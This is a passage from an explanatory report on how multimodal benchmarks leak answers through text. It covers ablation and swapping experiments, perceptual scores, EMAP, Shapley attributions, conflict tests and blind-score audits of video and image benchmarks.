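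Brown's team also built a faster version from a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. It trains in seconds and shows which features matter most, but someone has to design the features for each benchmark. They may accidentally create a feature that depends on the answer it is supposed to predict. To catch this mistake, the team suggests scrambling the answers in the held-out group and confirming that none of that group's features change. The YouTube-8M deletion experiment would fail this check because it used each video's own labels to decide which words to delete.

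### Removing the questions that leak

The stress test also scores each question, and designers can use these scores to decide what to rewrite or remove. Brown's team tried removing questions from VSI-Bench. The team made the best-known version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with filters it wrote by hand for each type of question. For example, one filter looked for objects close to the average size for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

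The table shows scores for LLaVA-Video-7B after training on the 10,000 extra questions. The last column was calculated for this report from the other two columns and the numbers of questions.

| | All questions | Questions kept | Questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With video | 57.1 | 48.7 | 64.3 |
| Without video | 44.7 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| Difference | 12.4 | 16.7 | 8.8 |

The score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, but some fall was inevitable because the filters removed questions with predictable answers. The difference between the scores with and without video is better evidence. It grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing 54% of the questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. The pruned benchmark therefore depends more on the video, at least for this model.

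The filters removed many questions that must have tested vision to some extent, because the video still raised scores on the removed questions by almost 9 points. They also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The benefit varied between the seven models that the team tested. The gap between scores with and without video grew by 6.8 and 4.3 points for the two models that had scored highest without video, while the change for the other five ranged from −0.5 to 2.2 points.

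Iterative Bias Pruning, an automated procedure, removes the highest-scoring questions, reruns the test on the rest and repeats. When it removed 54% of the questions within each type, the difference grew to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, better than random removal but worse than the hand-written filters. When it removed 19.5% without balancing the types, the difference did not change.

Which questions are removed also depends heavily on the tool. The language model picked 200 questions for removal and the random forest picked 1,000, but only 68 questions were in both sets. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 39. Brown's team did not rerun the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so nobody knows how much a model could still learn from its text.

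### Patterns that text alone cannot show

Some leaks are invisible in the text because they need two inputs at once. Suppose two channels upload videos of dogs and cats, and each channel shows a coloured logo in the corner:

| | Red logo | Blue logo |
|---|---|---|
| Title "Funny pets" | Dog | Cat |
| Title "Cute pets" | Cat | Dog |

If all four combinations of title and logo are equally common, neither the title nor the logo alone gives any information about the animal. A text-only baseline would score 50%, the same as guessing. But a model that receives both can get every video right without seeing or hearing an animal.

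Feng and colleagues built a dataset with this structure by adding code words to pairs of sentences from SNLI, the text-only dataset behind V-SNLI. They also found a milder case in the original data. A BERT model given only the second sentence of each pair was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so one word was enough to solve 15% of the items that had seemed to need the whole first sentence. For instance, the noun "camera" helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because children in front of cameras tend to smile.

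A high text-only score also does not show that a model given all the inputs relies on the text. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this on sentence pairs like those in SNLI, editing the first sentence so that a model seeing only the second must get the answer wrong. Models that saw both sentences got most of the edited pairs right, so they were using the first sentence even though they could often have managed without it. Testing whether an AudioSet model uses the sound likewise requires changing its inputs.

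## What does removing or swapping a modality show?

When a model receives a title along with a video, the natural way to measure the title's effect is to remove it. Researchers call this ablation, but they use the word for four different experiments, which can give very different results for the same model and titles.

### Four experiments with one name

| What the researcher does with the titles | Question it answers |
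|---|---|
| Trains a new model without them | How well can a model of this kind do from the video? |
| Runs a model trained with titles, but withholds them | How well does this model cope when titles are missing? |
| Gives the trained model blank titles | How does this model react to a blank? |
| Gives each clip another clip's title | Do this model's answers depend on having the right title? |

Retraining mainly tests the data. Because the new model never had titles, its score shows how much a model of that type can learn from the video. A text-only baseline is the same experiment, except that the model is trained only on the text.

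The other three experiments test a particular trained model. Withholding an input requires a model that can run without it, such as the AudioSet models of 2023, which averaged the outputs of whichever encoders received input. Most models cannot do this. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) explains that a typical model entangles its modalities, so it is hard to remove one and leave the rest working. Researchers therefore replace the modality they want to remove with a blank (an empty title, black frames or silence) or with the same modality from another item.

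Here are results for an invented benchmark with ten equally common classes:

| Training inputs | Test inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Titles and video | Titles and video | 88% |
| Titles | Titles | 85% |
| Video | Video | 50% |
| Titles and video | Video, titles withheld | 42% |
| Titles and video | Video, blank titles | 31% |
| Titles and video | Video, swapped titles | 20% |
| Titles and video | Titles, swapped video | 84% |

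Retraining without titles lowers the score by 38 points, compared with 3 points for retraining without video. The video adds very little for a model that already has titles, although a model can get half the clips right from the video alone.

The model trained on both video and titles scores 42% when run without titles, 8 points below the model trained only on video, because it learned to depend on the titles. Blank titles lower the score by another 11 points, perhaps because the model had never been given an empty title and its output became erratic.

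Swapping the titles lowers the score most, to 20%, because a wrong title misleads the model. One swapped title in ten comes from a clip of the same class and does no harm. If the model still gets 88% of those clips right, it gets only about 12% of the others. The 68-point fall is good evidence that the model relies on titles, but it includes the effect of misleading the model, so it doesn't measure how much titles contribute to the score. The 4-point fall with swapped video confirms that the model relies on the video much less.

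### When two inputs carry the same information

A model can use titles and still score almost as well without them if the same information appears elsewhere in the input. Suppose every video opens with its title on the screen. A model might use the title field when it is filled and the on-screen title when it is empty, so its score would hardly change unless the researcher removed both. This could plausibly happen with the YouTube scam videos, whose frames often show the same web addresses and offers as the description.

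Titles and video overlap a lot even in the invented benchmark. If titles alone give the right class for 85 clips in 100, and video alone for 50, then either one is enough by itself for at least 35 of them.

Madvil, Bitton and Schwartz (2023), in *Read, Look or Listen?*, measured this overlap in TVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about scenes from television shows. For 650 questions about *Friends*, they showed some workers only the frames, gave others only the subtitles, and played others only the sound. Five workers answered each question in each condition, and the majority answer counted. The team then trained classifiers on these results to estimate which modalities were enough to answer the remaining questions. More than 70% of the questions could be answered from at least two of the modalities separately, and more than 15% from any one of the three. Much of this overlap is between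 subtitles and speech, which contain the same words.

The team then hid inputs from MERLOT Reserve, a model trained on all three modalities. It scored 81% with all inputs, 69% with subtitles only, 68% with sound only and 57% with frames only. On questions that any one modality could answer, subtitles alone came within 3 points of its score with all inputs. The workers' answers show that these questions don't require frames or sound, so the small gap could come from the questions rather than the model.

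Removing inputs sometimes raised accuracy. On "who" questions, MERLOT Reserve scored 88% with all its inputs and 95% with only the subtitles. Madvil and colleagues also wrote 150 questions that required more than one modality, and the model got 41% of them right, about half its usual score.

In information theory, partial information decomposition divides what two inputs reveal about an answer into redundant information (available from either), unique information (available from only one) and synergistic information (available only from the two together). Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, give an example of redundancy in which a question asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map highlighting Wyoming, so either the words or the map is enough to identify the state.

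Accuracy scores cannot fully separate these components. In the invented benchmark, accuracy is 75 points above guessing with titles alone, 40 with video alone, and 78 with both. The two separate gains add up to 115 points, 37 more than the gain with both. That difference equals redundancy minus synergy, so it could reflect 37 points of redundancy and no synergy, or 45 points of redundancy and 8 of synergy.

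The problem is worse for single questions. Zhang and colleagues had people label 3,000 questions about images by whether they could be answered from the image alone, the text alone, either one alone, or only both together. They then tried to predict these labels from how accurately a group of models answered with and without each input. The raw differences in accuracy matched the human label for 41.5% of the questions, compared with 25% for guessing. A more elaborate method, which also estimated the overlap from the content of each question, reached 61.3%. Ablation results are therefore weak grounds for deleting any particular question from a benchmark.

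### When the blank itself does the damage

A large fall in accuracy can be just as misleading if the model has never encountered a blank input. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) selected 658 AudioSet clips in which a single visible object makes the sound. They asked several models which class best describes each clip's picture and which best describes its sound. When they replaced the frames with black images, PandaGPT stopped producing coherent answers. Its fall in accuracy therefore reflects how it responds to black images, and is very little evidence of how it uses normal ones.

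Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the opposite problem. With black frames, it still answered 45% of the questions about the picture correctly, compared with 77% normally, presumably by guessing from the sound. With the sound replaced by silence, it answered 54% of the questions about the sound correctly according to the paper's table, or 47% according to its text. In these clips the picture usually gives away the sound, so replacing the sound with silence doesn't show whether the model normally uses it.

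Chen and colleagues then trained the model to answer each question from the right modality. Afterwards it scored only 9% on picture questions when the frames were black and 16% on sound questions when the audio was silent. The large fall was a good sign, because the model had mostly stopped guessing from the other input.

Trying several replacements for the title can show whether a drop in score comes from the blank itself. If the score falls 50 points with an empty title but only 5 with the word "video", the first drop mainly reflects how the model handles empty titles. Another method is to hide titles occasionally during training, so that the model learns to handle missing ones. But this changes the model, so the result may not hold for the one whose published score was in question.

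### Swapping in detail

Gat and colleagues prefer swapping because every replacement is a real input and the tester has no settings to choose. They define the perceptual score of a modality as

> (accuracy with all inputs − accuracy with that modality swapped) / *Z*

Dividing by *Z* makes results comparable. To compare tasks, *Z* is 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. To compare models on one task, *Z* is the model's own accuracy. In the invented benchmark, the titles' score is 0.68/0.90 = 0.76 with the first *Z* and 0.68/0.88 = 0.77 with the second.

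One of their tests used Social-IQ, in which a model watches a YouTube video of a social situation and judges whether an answer to a question about it is correct. A standard model was right 64.84% of the time. Its accuracy was 63.79% when it was given another item's video, but 56.73% when it was given another item's answer, slightly worse than always choosing the more common label (57.14%). The team also trained a new model on the answers alone, without the videos or questions, and it scored 68.65%. Correct answers tended to be cheerful and incorrect ones gloomy, and an off-the-shelf program for detecting the tone of a sentence scored 66.7% with no training on the dataset.

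The two experiments support each other. Retraining shows that the answers give away the label, and swapping shows that the standard model barely used the video. It did use the video a little. The model was only 7.7 points better than always choosing the common label, and swapping the video removed 1.05 of those points, or 14%, a share that neither version of *Z* shows.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of question. Gat and colleagues swapped the images given to CSS, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its overall accuracy fell from 58% to 36%, so it clearly used the images, but its accuracy on yes/no questions fell only from 83.1% to 82.5%. For an audio benchmark, the equivalent precaution is to report the drop in performance for each class, since a model might recognize music from the audio but clarinets from the title.

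Swapping, like blanking, can create unrealistic inputs, because a real title and a real video can form a pair that never occurs in practice, such as a title about barking dogs over footage of a fire engine. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that the perceptual score therefore also measures how strongly the modalities correlate in the dataset. It separates swaps within a class from swaps between classes, which can have opposite effects that cancel out in the average.

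If a dog clip gets the title of another dog clip and the score stays the same, the model was probably using only what the title reveals about the class. If the score falls, the model may have been using something more specific, such as the name of a series whose other episodes were in the training set. Swaps between classes test whether the model depends on the title coming from the right class. Deliberately choosing titles from a different class matters most when there are few classes, because with two equally common classes, half of all random swaps leave the class unchanged.

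### Photos that changed one prediction in 228

Blanking and swapping a modality are most convincing when their results agree, as they did for a benchmark of Nepali misinformation. *NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) pairs each of 545 real photos with a true caption and a false one, and the model has to decide whether a caption fits its photo. Because every photo appears once with each label, the photo alone doesn't reveal the label, and a model should have to compare it with the caption.

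The models did as well with the captions alone as with the photos added. MuRIL, a language model, had an F1 score, averaged over the two classes, of 93.95 from the captions alone and 93.33 when combined with an image model. (The test set has only 228 captions, so the difference amounts to one or two predictions.) Another pair, mBERT for text and ResNet-50 for images, scored 94.65 without the photos and 94.56 with them.

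Khatiwada ran the replacement tests on the model combining mBERT and ResNet-50, training it five times from different random starting points. Swapping the photos or replacing them with black images changed at most one of the 228 predictions in any run. The model was not using the photos. Redundancy with the text can't explain this result, because the photos alone contain no information about the label.

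mBERT relied mostly on punctuation. Of the true captions, 97.8% ended in a full stop or a danda, the vertical stroke that ends a Nepali sentence, compared with 10.8% of the false ones. After Khatiwada stripped the punctuation and retrained the models, mBERT fell to 73.90 and the model combining text and photos fell to 72.58, so adding the photos still didn't help. However, 754 training captions may have been too few for the models to learn how to compare a photo with a caption.

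### Two numbers for an audit

How predictable the labels are and how much a model uses the evidence are separate questions, so Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, proposes reporting a number for each:

> MPDS = accuracy from metadata alone / accuracy of the full system
>
> ΔEvi = accuracy of the full system − accuracy with shuffled evidence

MPDS stands for Metadata Prior Dominance Score. The metadata are simple facts about an item, such as its question type, and the evidence is the passage meant to determine the answer. For ΔEvi, each item keeps its question and label but gets another item's passage.

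Shao built an artificial dataset to show why MPDS is not enough. It imitates HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Shuffling the passages made no difference (ΔEvi was exactly zero), yet MPDS was 0.643, meaning that the metadata recovered less than two-thirds of the full accuracy. A tester who looked only at MPDS might wrongly assume that the evidence supplied the rest. Correcting MPDS for lucky guesses would have made the dataset look even safer, since the corrected figure was 0.03. Shao found no natural benchmark with this combination of scores, so the example shows only that the mistake is possible.

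ΔEvi can mislead too, if the model is too weak to use the evidence. Shao measured it on two established datasets, first with a simple classifier based on word counts and then with four language models:

| Dataset | Task | ΔEvi, word counts | ΔEvi, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | −0.01 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| FEVER | Does a passage support a claim? | 0.13 | 0.63 to 0.68 |

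Results from the stronger models show that the first sentence in SNLI matters, although it looks irrelevant with the simple classifier. Even so, one of the stronger models could correctly label 60% of the pairs from the second sentence alone.

The high values for FEVER also need interpretation. When the passages were shuffled, one model declined to judge at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims. Declining is sensible when the passage is irrelevant, but the test counts it as an error unless it was the original label. ΔEvi shows that the evidence affects the answers, but not that the model reasons well about it.

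ΔEvi can stay near zero even with strong models if almost all the test items have the same label. It stayed at 0.002 or below on a version of the real HotpotQA with labels that Shao generated by a rule. But 578 of the 600 test items had the same label, so a model could do very well without reading anything.

All these data are text. On a video benchmark, the title would take the place of the metadata, and the video and its soundtrack would be the evidence. The audit could then go like this:

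1. Train a model on titles alone and divide its score by the full model's. In the invented benchmark, MPDS is 85/88, or 0.97.
2. Give each clip another clip's video and soundtrack, and keep its title and label. Accuracy falls from 88% to 84%, so ΔEvi is 0.04.
3. Repeat step 2 with different shuffles and report the average and the spread. Shao used eight shuffles and recommends at least 20.
4. Train the video part of the model by itself. If it scores 50%, it can recognise a good deal, and the small ΔEvi means that the full model isn't using that ability. If it scores 10%, it has learned nothing, and the test should start again with a better video model.

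Step 2 should swap the frames and the sound together, because a model can infer a bark from a visible dog. To test whether the model uses the sound, a second run can swap only the sound. For common labels such as "Music", a random replacement will often contain music too, so the score for that class will hardly fall. It is better to calculate the fall for each class separately and to draw replacements from clips that lack the label.

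### Setting the title against the video

In a conflict test, the experimenter pairs a title from one class with a video from another and counts how often the model's answer matches each. For example, a siren clip might get the title "Dogs Barking for 10 Hours". The answer "siren" would match the video, and "bark" would match the title. Unlike the shuffling test, this shows whether a false title leads the model to the title's class or to some other wrong answer.

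Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, used the test on models that understand speech. Each of 57,602 items combined a recorded sentence with a transcript in which one detail was wrong, such as "five cats" for "three cats". The prompt warned that the transcript might be incorrect and told the model to answer from what it heard. The result is the share of usable answers that followed the text:

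> text share = followed text / (followed text + followed audio)

The rate was 16.6% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 48.8% for Ultravox and 63.2% for Qwen2-Audio. In Billa's controls, Gemini answered 97% of the questions correctly from the audio alone and 98% from the text alone, so poor audio recognition did not cause its errors. When a correct transcript replaced the recording, so that two texts contradicted each other, Gemini followed the wrong one only 1.6% of the time.

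The share also depends heavily on the instructions. On a subset of the items, Gemini's share fell from 19.0% to 3.8% when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. It rose to 33% when the model had to write out what it heard before answering. A conflict test should therefore use the same prompt as the benchmark.

Leaving out unusable answers can make a change look bigger than it is. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) paired sounds with contradictory images. Before any special training, 42.8% of answers followed the sound, 56.6% followed the image and 0.6% were unusable. After training with modality dropout, which hides one input at random, the shares were 43.8%, 41.6% and 14.6%. The sound's share rose by about 8 points among usable answers but by only 1 point among all answers, because most of the answers that stopped following the image became unusable.

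A title differs from a video not only in modality but also in stating in words what the video shows. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences by using both photographs and pictures of a written sentence, such as "A cat is involved here", and both real sounds and spoken sentences. Each item combined an image, a sound and a text that all disagreed. When the sound was a spoken sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image in 49.7% of cases if it was a photograph, but only 12.7% if it was a written sentence. Google's Gemma 4 showed the opposite pattern for sound. When the image was a photograph, it followed real sounds in 0.9% of cases and spoken sentences in 25.4%.

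If a model follows the title when it conflicts with the video, it may favour text, or it may favour plain statements in any modality. A tester can tell which by having a synthetic voice read the title aloud, or by writing it on a blank frame, and running the test again.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is the closest to adding a title to an AudioSet clip. They swapped the soundtrack for one from a different class, or added a false caption such as "Vehicle" to the question. When the soundtrack is swapped, the correct answer to the sound question is the new sound. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B before and after the training described above.

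| Condition | Picture, before | Sound, before | Picture, after | Sound, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 76.7% | 46.6% | 94.7% | 88.1% |
| Swapped soundtrack | 58.7% | 25.2% | 94.4% | 79.8% |
| False caption | 37.8% | 12.0% | 91.9% | 28.6% |

A false caption of a few words lowered accuracy more than a whole false soundtrack did. Chen and colleagues present the last row as a success for their training, because accuracy with a false caption rose on both questions. But on sound questions, the trained model loses 60 points when the caption is false, compared with 35 before training. It had learned to ignore a contradictory picture but could still be misled by text. The scores also don't show how many of the wrong answers repeated the caption, which a full conflict test would count.

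Following the title can be reasonable. In the invented benchmark, a title identifies the class 85% of the time and the video only 50%, so a model will score best if it usually follows the title when the two disagree. A conflict test shows which input the model follows, but not how much the other input contributes on ordinary clips, where the two mostly agree.

### Adding clues or combining them

A model can use both inputs and still never relate one to the other. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if its score for a class is a sum of one number from the text *t* and one from the image or video *v*:

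> *f*(*t*, *v*) = *f*ₜ(*t*) + *f*ᵥ(*v*)

Any other model is interactive, meaning that the effect of the title depends on the video. To test whether a trained model benefits from interactions, Hessel and Lee calculate the additive model that comes closest to it. They call this EMAP, for empirical multimodally-additive projection. It requires running the model on every combination of the *N* texts and *N* images in the test set:

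> EMAP(*t*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) = average of *f*(*t*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) over all *j* + average of *f*(*t*ⱼ, *v*ᵢ) over all *j* − average of *f*(*t*ⱼ, *v*ₖ) over all *j* and *k*

The first average is the text's contribution regardless of the image, and the second is the image's contribution regardless of the text. Adding them counts the model's overall average twice, so the formula subtracts it once.

The pet videos with coloured logos, in which only the combination of title and logo identifies the animal, show what EMAP removes. Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative one "cat":

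| | Red logo | Blue logo |
|---|---|---|
| "Funny pets" | +2 | −2 |
| "Cute pets" | −2 | +2 |

Every row and column averages zero, so EMAP gives zero for all four videos. A model that was always right can now only guess. Compare a model that adds 3 points for a title that mentions a dog and 1 point for a bark, and subtracts the same amounts for a cat and a meow:

| | Bark | Meow |
|---|---|---|
| Title mentions a dog | +4 | +2 |
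| Title mentions a cat | −2 | −4 |

For the clip with a dog title and a bark, the row average is 3, the column average is 1 and the overall average is 0, so EMAP returns the original score of 4. The other three scores also stay the same. Yet the title determines every answer in this table, regardless of the sound. EMAP alone therefore can't detect a leaking title. It shows whether a model combines its inputs, but a swap is still needed to find out which input the model relies on.

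Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on two sets of questions about images, which their designers had balanced so that a model must relate the question to the picture. As expected, EMAP lowered the accuracy of a model called LXMERT, from 70.3% to 40.5% on one set and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other. On six of seven further tasks, based on social media posts with text and images, EMAP made almost no difference. In one, which asked for the sentiment of tweets, an interactive model scored 80.9%, its EMAP version 80.7%, and a simple additive model 76.1%. Interactions between text and image therefore explain very little of the interactive model's advantage over the additive one.

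How much this matters depends on the benchmark. A good AudioSet model could be additive, because recognising a bark requires only the sound. But deciding whether a caption misdescribes a photo requires comparing the two, so a high EMAP score on that task would suggest that the model has found a shortcut. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 clips need a million runs. For large test sets, Hessel and Lee suggest using repeated random samples of about 500 items.

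Other methods try to give each modality a percentage of the credit. Many use Shapley values, which come from game theory and average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. In the invented benchmark, titles add 75 points to the 10% from guessing if they come first and 38 if they come after the video, for an average of 56.5. Video adds 40 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes after the titles, for an average of 21.5. Titles therefore get 72% of the total gain of 78 points, and video gets 28%. These percentages don't show how much of the information is redundant, because the method splits the redundant part evenly between the inputs.

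*MM-SHAP* (2022) uses Shapley values to measure how much each modality contributes to a model's predictions, rather than to its accuracy. Accuracy misses cases in which the model used an input and still got the answer wrong. For example, a model might use a video of a wolf but answer "dog". Swapping the video may change the answer to "car", but accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. Across six models and four tasks with images and text, *MM-SHAP* found that some models relied too much on text and others too much on images. Calculating these contributions still requires running the model with parts of its input missing, so they too can be distorted if the blanks that replace those parts are unfamiliar to the model.

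## How common is the problem in benchmarks for current models?

Most benchmarks for current models don't include titles. A typical item is a video or image with a question and several answer options, so any leak comes from the question and the options. Benchmark designers can't leave out the question as they could a title, because it is part of the task. The question and options can also give away the answer in more ways than a title can. The question may contain its own answer, the correct option may be worded differently from the others, or a model may know enough about the world to answer without the video or image.

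Auditors test for this by withholding the video or image and measuring how well models still do, which is often called the blind score. In the largest such audit, from October 2026, models without the video came close to the full score on 35 of 115 video benchmarks.

### Five levels of attack

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, took 115 English multiple-choice benchmarks that don't require sound and sampled up to 300 questions from each. To get a reference score, they usually gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the question, the options and 32 frames of the video. They then ran "attackers", which are models and simple programs that receive only part of this input or a damaged version of it. The attackers have five levels of access, and each level adds to the one before:

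| Level | What the attackers can use | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options | 17 |
| Text | The question | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions in the benchmark, with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Never breaks | | 38 |

A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where the best attacker comes within 5 percentage points of the reference score:

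> accuracy of best attacker ≥ reference accuracy − 5 points

The paper subtracts the chance score from both sides, which doesn't change the result. Suppose Gemini answers 60% of the questions correctly with the frames. If the best attacker scores 40% from the options and 56% with the question added, the benchmark breaks at the text level.

The clues in published examples vary widely. In ExAct, a model must choose which of five expert comments fits a video of someone practising a skill. Given only the comments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose correctly for 240 of 300 questions. In one question about a basketball shot, the correct comment is the only one that uses "participant" instead of "player", and the only one that gives no reason for its advice.

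The text of a question in MMR-V can give away the answer. One question asks for a suitable title for the video, and ten of the eleven options are generic phrases about technology and society. The other option names an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, and both models that were given the text chose it.

TimeScope is vulnerable at the pool level because it contains repeated questions. Two of them ask what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee, with the same options and answer, so a program can copy the answer from one to the other. Another pool-level attack is to learn patterns from some questions and apply them to the rest, as in the test-set stress test.

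Attackers can break the 35 benchmarks in the first three rows without any information from the video. Breaking the 42 in the next two rows takes some visual information, but not the whole video in the right order. Weaker leaks are much more common than breaks. Attackers given only the answer options scored significantly above chance on 78 of the 115 benchmarks.

A benchmark can break without a serious leak, however. If guessing gives 25% and the reference model scores only 29%, an attacker that guesses will break the benchmark. Song and colleagues found that option-level breaks were especially common where the reference score was close to chance, so some of those 17 benchmarks may be too hard for the reference model. The text-level breaks are more convincing evidence of leaks because the reference model scored far above chance in most of them.

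A stronger attacker might still break a benchmark that survives every level. The audit also left out open-ended questions and any benchmark that needs sound, so it gives no estimate of how common the problem is in sound recognition.

### Are newer benchmarks worse?

Of the 26 benchmarks released up to 2024, 5 (19%) break before any visual input, compared with 30 of the 89 (34%) released in 2025 and 2026. A difference of that size could be chance.

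By level, about 15% of both the older and the newer benchmarks break on the options alone, so that rate has not risen. The text and pool levels account for 17 of the newer benchmarks but only one of the older ones, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. Song and colleagues point out that many recent benchmarks use language models to write or refine their questions and answers. Another language model may find such text easier to predict. This explanation is plausible, but release dates alone can't confirm it.

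### Six benchmarks without their videos

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, looked more closely at six well-known video benchmarks. Their study, from November 2026, used Gemini 3.6 Flash. These are its accuracies in per cent:

| Benchmark | Chance | Simple rule | No video | Black video | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 80.6 |
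| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 42.5 | 86.7 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 84.1 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 68.2 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 74.7 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 82.6 |

Without the video, the model beat chance on all six benchmarks, by 6.2 points (Perception Test) to 27.6 points (EgoSchema). The "simple rule" column shows, for each benchmark, the best result from five rules that use no model, such as choosing the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. These results beat chance by 3 to 10 points.

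Scores with black videos and with no video differed by at most 4.1 points, so the black input itself doesn't seem to have confused the model.

On average, the model kept 51% of its accuracy without the video. Part of that is guesswork, so Piercy and colleagues also calculated how much of the margin above chance remained:

> (accuracy without video − chance) / (accuracy with video − chance)

On EgoSchema, the text supplies 27.6/60.6, or about 45%, of what these models achieve beyond guessing. The average over the six benchmarks is 29%, and the lowest figure is 12%, for Perception Test. The video supplies the rest.

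The team also reported that most of the blind advantage disappeared when they removed the question. However, this test hid the options as well, so the model watched the video and had to name a letter without knowing what any letter stood for. Scores close to chance in this test show that the model can't do well by favouring certain letters, but they don't show whether the useful clues are in the question or in the options.

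Mistakes in the answer keys don't explain the blind scores either. For LVBench, the team had 34 annotators answer the questions again, then corrected 313 of 1,530 answers. With the corrected answers, the score without video rose from 40.7% to 41.8%.

An auditor could miss the leak in QBench-Video by relying on its official scoring program, which accepts only a bare letter such as B. The model often wrote its letter in parentheses, so on one run without video the program scored it at 17.3%, well below chance. When the team accepted the parentheses, the same answers scored 50.8%.

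### Questions about still images

Image benchmarks have the same problem. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, without the images, and collected eight answers per question from each model. The models were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the university-level benchmark. These figures include lucky guesses.

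The team treated a question as answerable from text alone if the models' average accuracy on it was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. By this rule, 40.7% of the questions were answerable from text alone.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this to wording that makes only one answer plausible and to factual knowledge the models already have. For MMMU, knowledge is probably the main cause, because the test-set stress test found almost no exploitable patterns in its questions.

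### When the video lowers the score

In one benchmark about traffic accidents, models did better without the video than with it. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, tested four open models on four such benchmarks in June 2026. They used two measures:

> Blind Gap = accuracy without video − chance
>
> Visual Gain = accuracy with video − accuracy without video

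A benchmark that tests vision well should have a Blind Gap near zero and a large Visual Gain. The averages for the four models were:

| Benchmark | Chance | Without video | With video | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20% | 53.25% | 48.64% | −4.6 |
| AccidentBench | 25% | 29.97% | 33.05% | +3.1 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25% | 30.89% | 42.71% | +11.8 |
| VRU-Accident | 25% | 46.91% | 62.61% | +15.7 |

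On MM-AU, removing the video raised accuracy for all four models, by 0.2 to 9.5 points. The team suspected that 16 frames might be too few to show the accident, so they tried one of the models with 8, 64 and 256 frames. Its accuracy fell with each increase. Perhaps the text already indicates the right answer and the video misleads the model. All four models have only around eight billion parameters, and a stronger model might make better use of the video.

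VRU-Accident shows why a single measure isn't enough. It has the largest Visual Gain of the four, so the video matters, but models score 22 points above chance without it. SUTD-TrafficQA has a smaller Visual Gain and a much smaller Blind Gap, of 5.9 points. Korkut and colleagues consider it the best test of vision among the four, even though models score 20 points lower on it than on VRU-Accident.

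### Benchmarks that need the picture

Some benchmarks are almost impossible without the image or video. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about things people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the 25 models they tested, answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the images and videos, its score fell to 6.6%.

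The format explains part of the difference from the multiple-choice benchmarks. The questions are open-ended, so there are no options to compare, and a random guess is usually wrong. In the blind test, the model was also instructed not to guess if it lacked the information. It would probably have scored somewhat higher than 6.6% if it had been required to answer every question.

Most of the remaining successes look like luck. The model tried each question three times without the video. It got 67 of the 522 right at least once, but only 4 right every time. Many of these questions have two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. Another question was which side of a player a puck passed on. The model got this right on its first attempt without the video, but got it wrong all three times with the video.

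At least one question leaked its answer by asking what natural process had created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing". The blind model suggested a flash flood or a flow of mud and debris, and made up uprooted trees as evidence. The grader, another model that compared the answer with a reference answer, marked it correct.

Song and colleagues also assembled a benchmark, called Video-Index like their paper, from 840 hard questions that their attackers had failed to answer. GPT-6 Astra, working with tools for inspecting the videos, scored 79.3% on it, but only 18.7% without the videos. Human volunteers scored 55.0% with the videos and 17.5% without them. The scores without video are low partly because of how the team chose the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model they had used to screen out easy questions, scored 1.4% without video, far worse than guessing.

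A benchmark can also be hard without being a good test of vision. For *KMMMU*, a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) started with 68,214 questions and removed every one that any of four models answered correctly with the image, which left 3,466. This removes many questions that a model could answer from the text, but the remaining ones may be hard for reasons that have little to do with the image. In one published example, a model read a table in the image correctly and then confused two categories of vehicle in Korean law. A low score with the image is therefore no evidence that a question depends on it. Testing for that dependence requires comparing scores with and without the image, using a model that can answer a good share of the questions when it has the image.

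### What does a blind score above chance prove?

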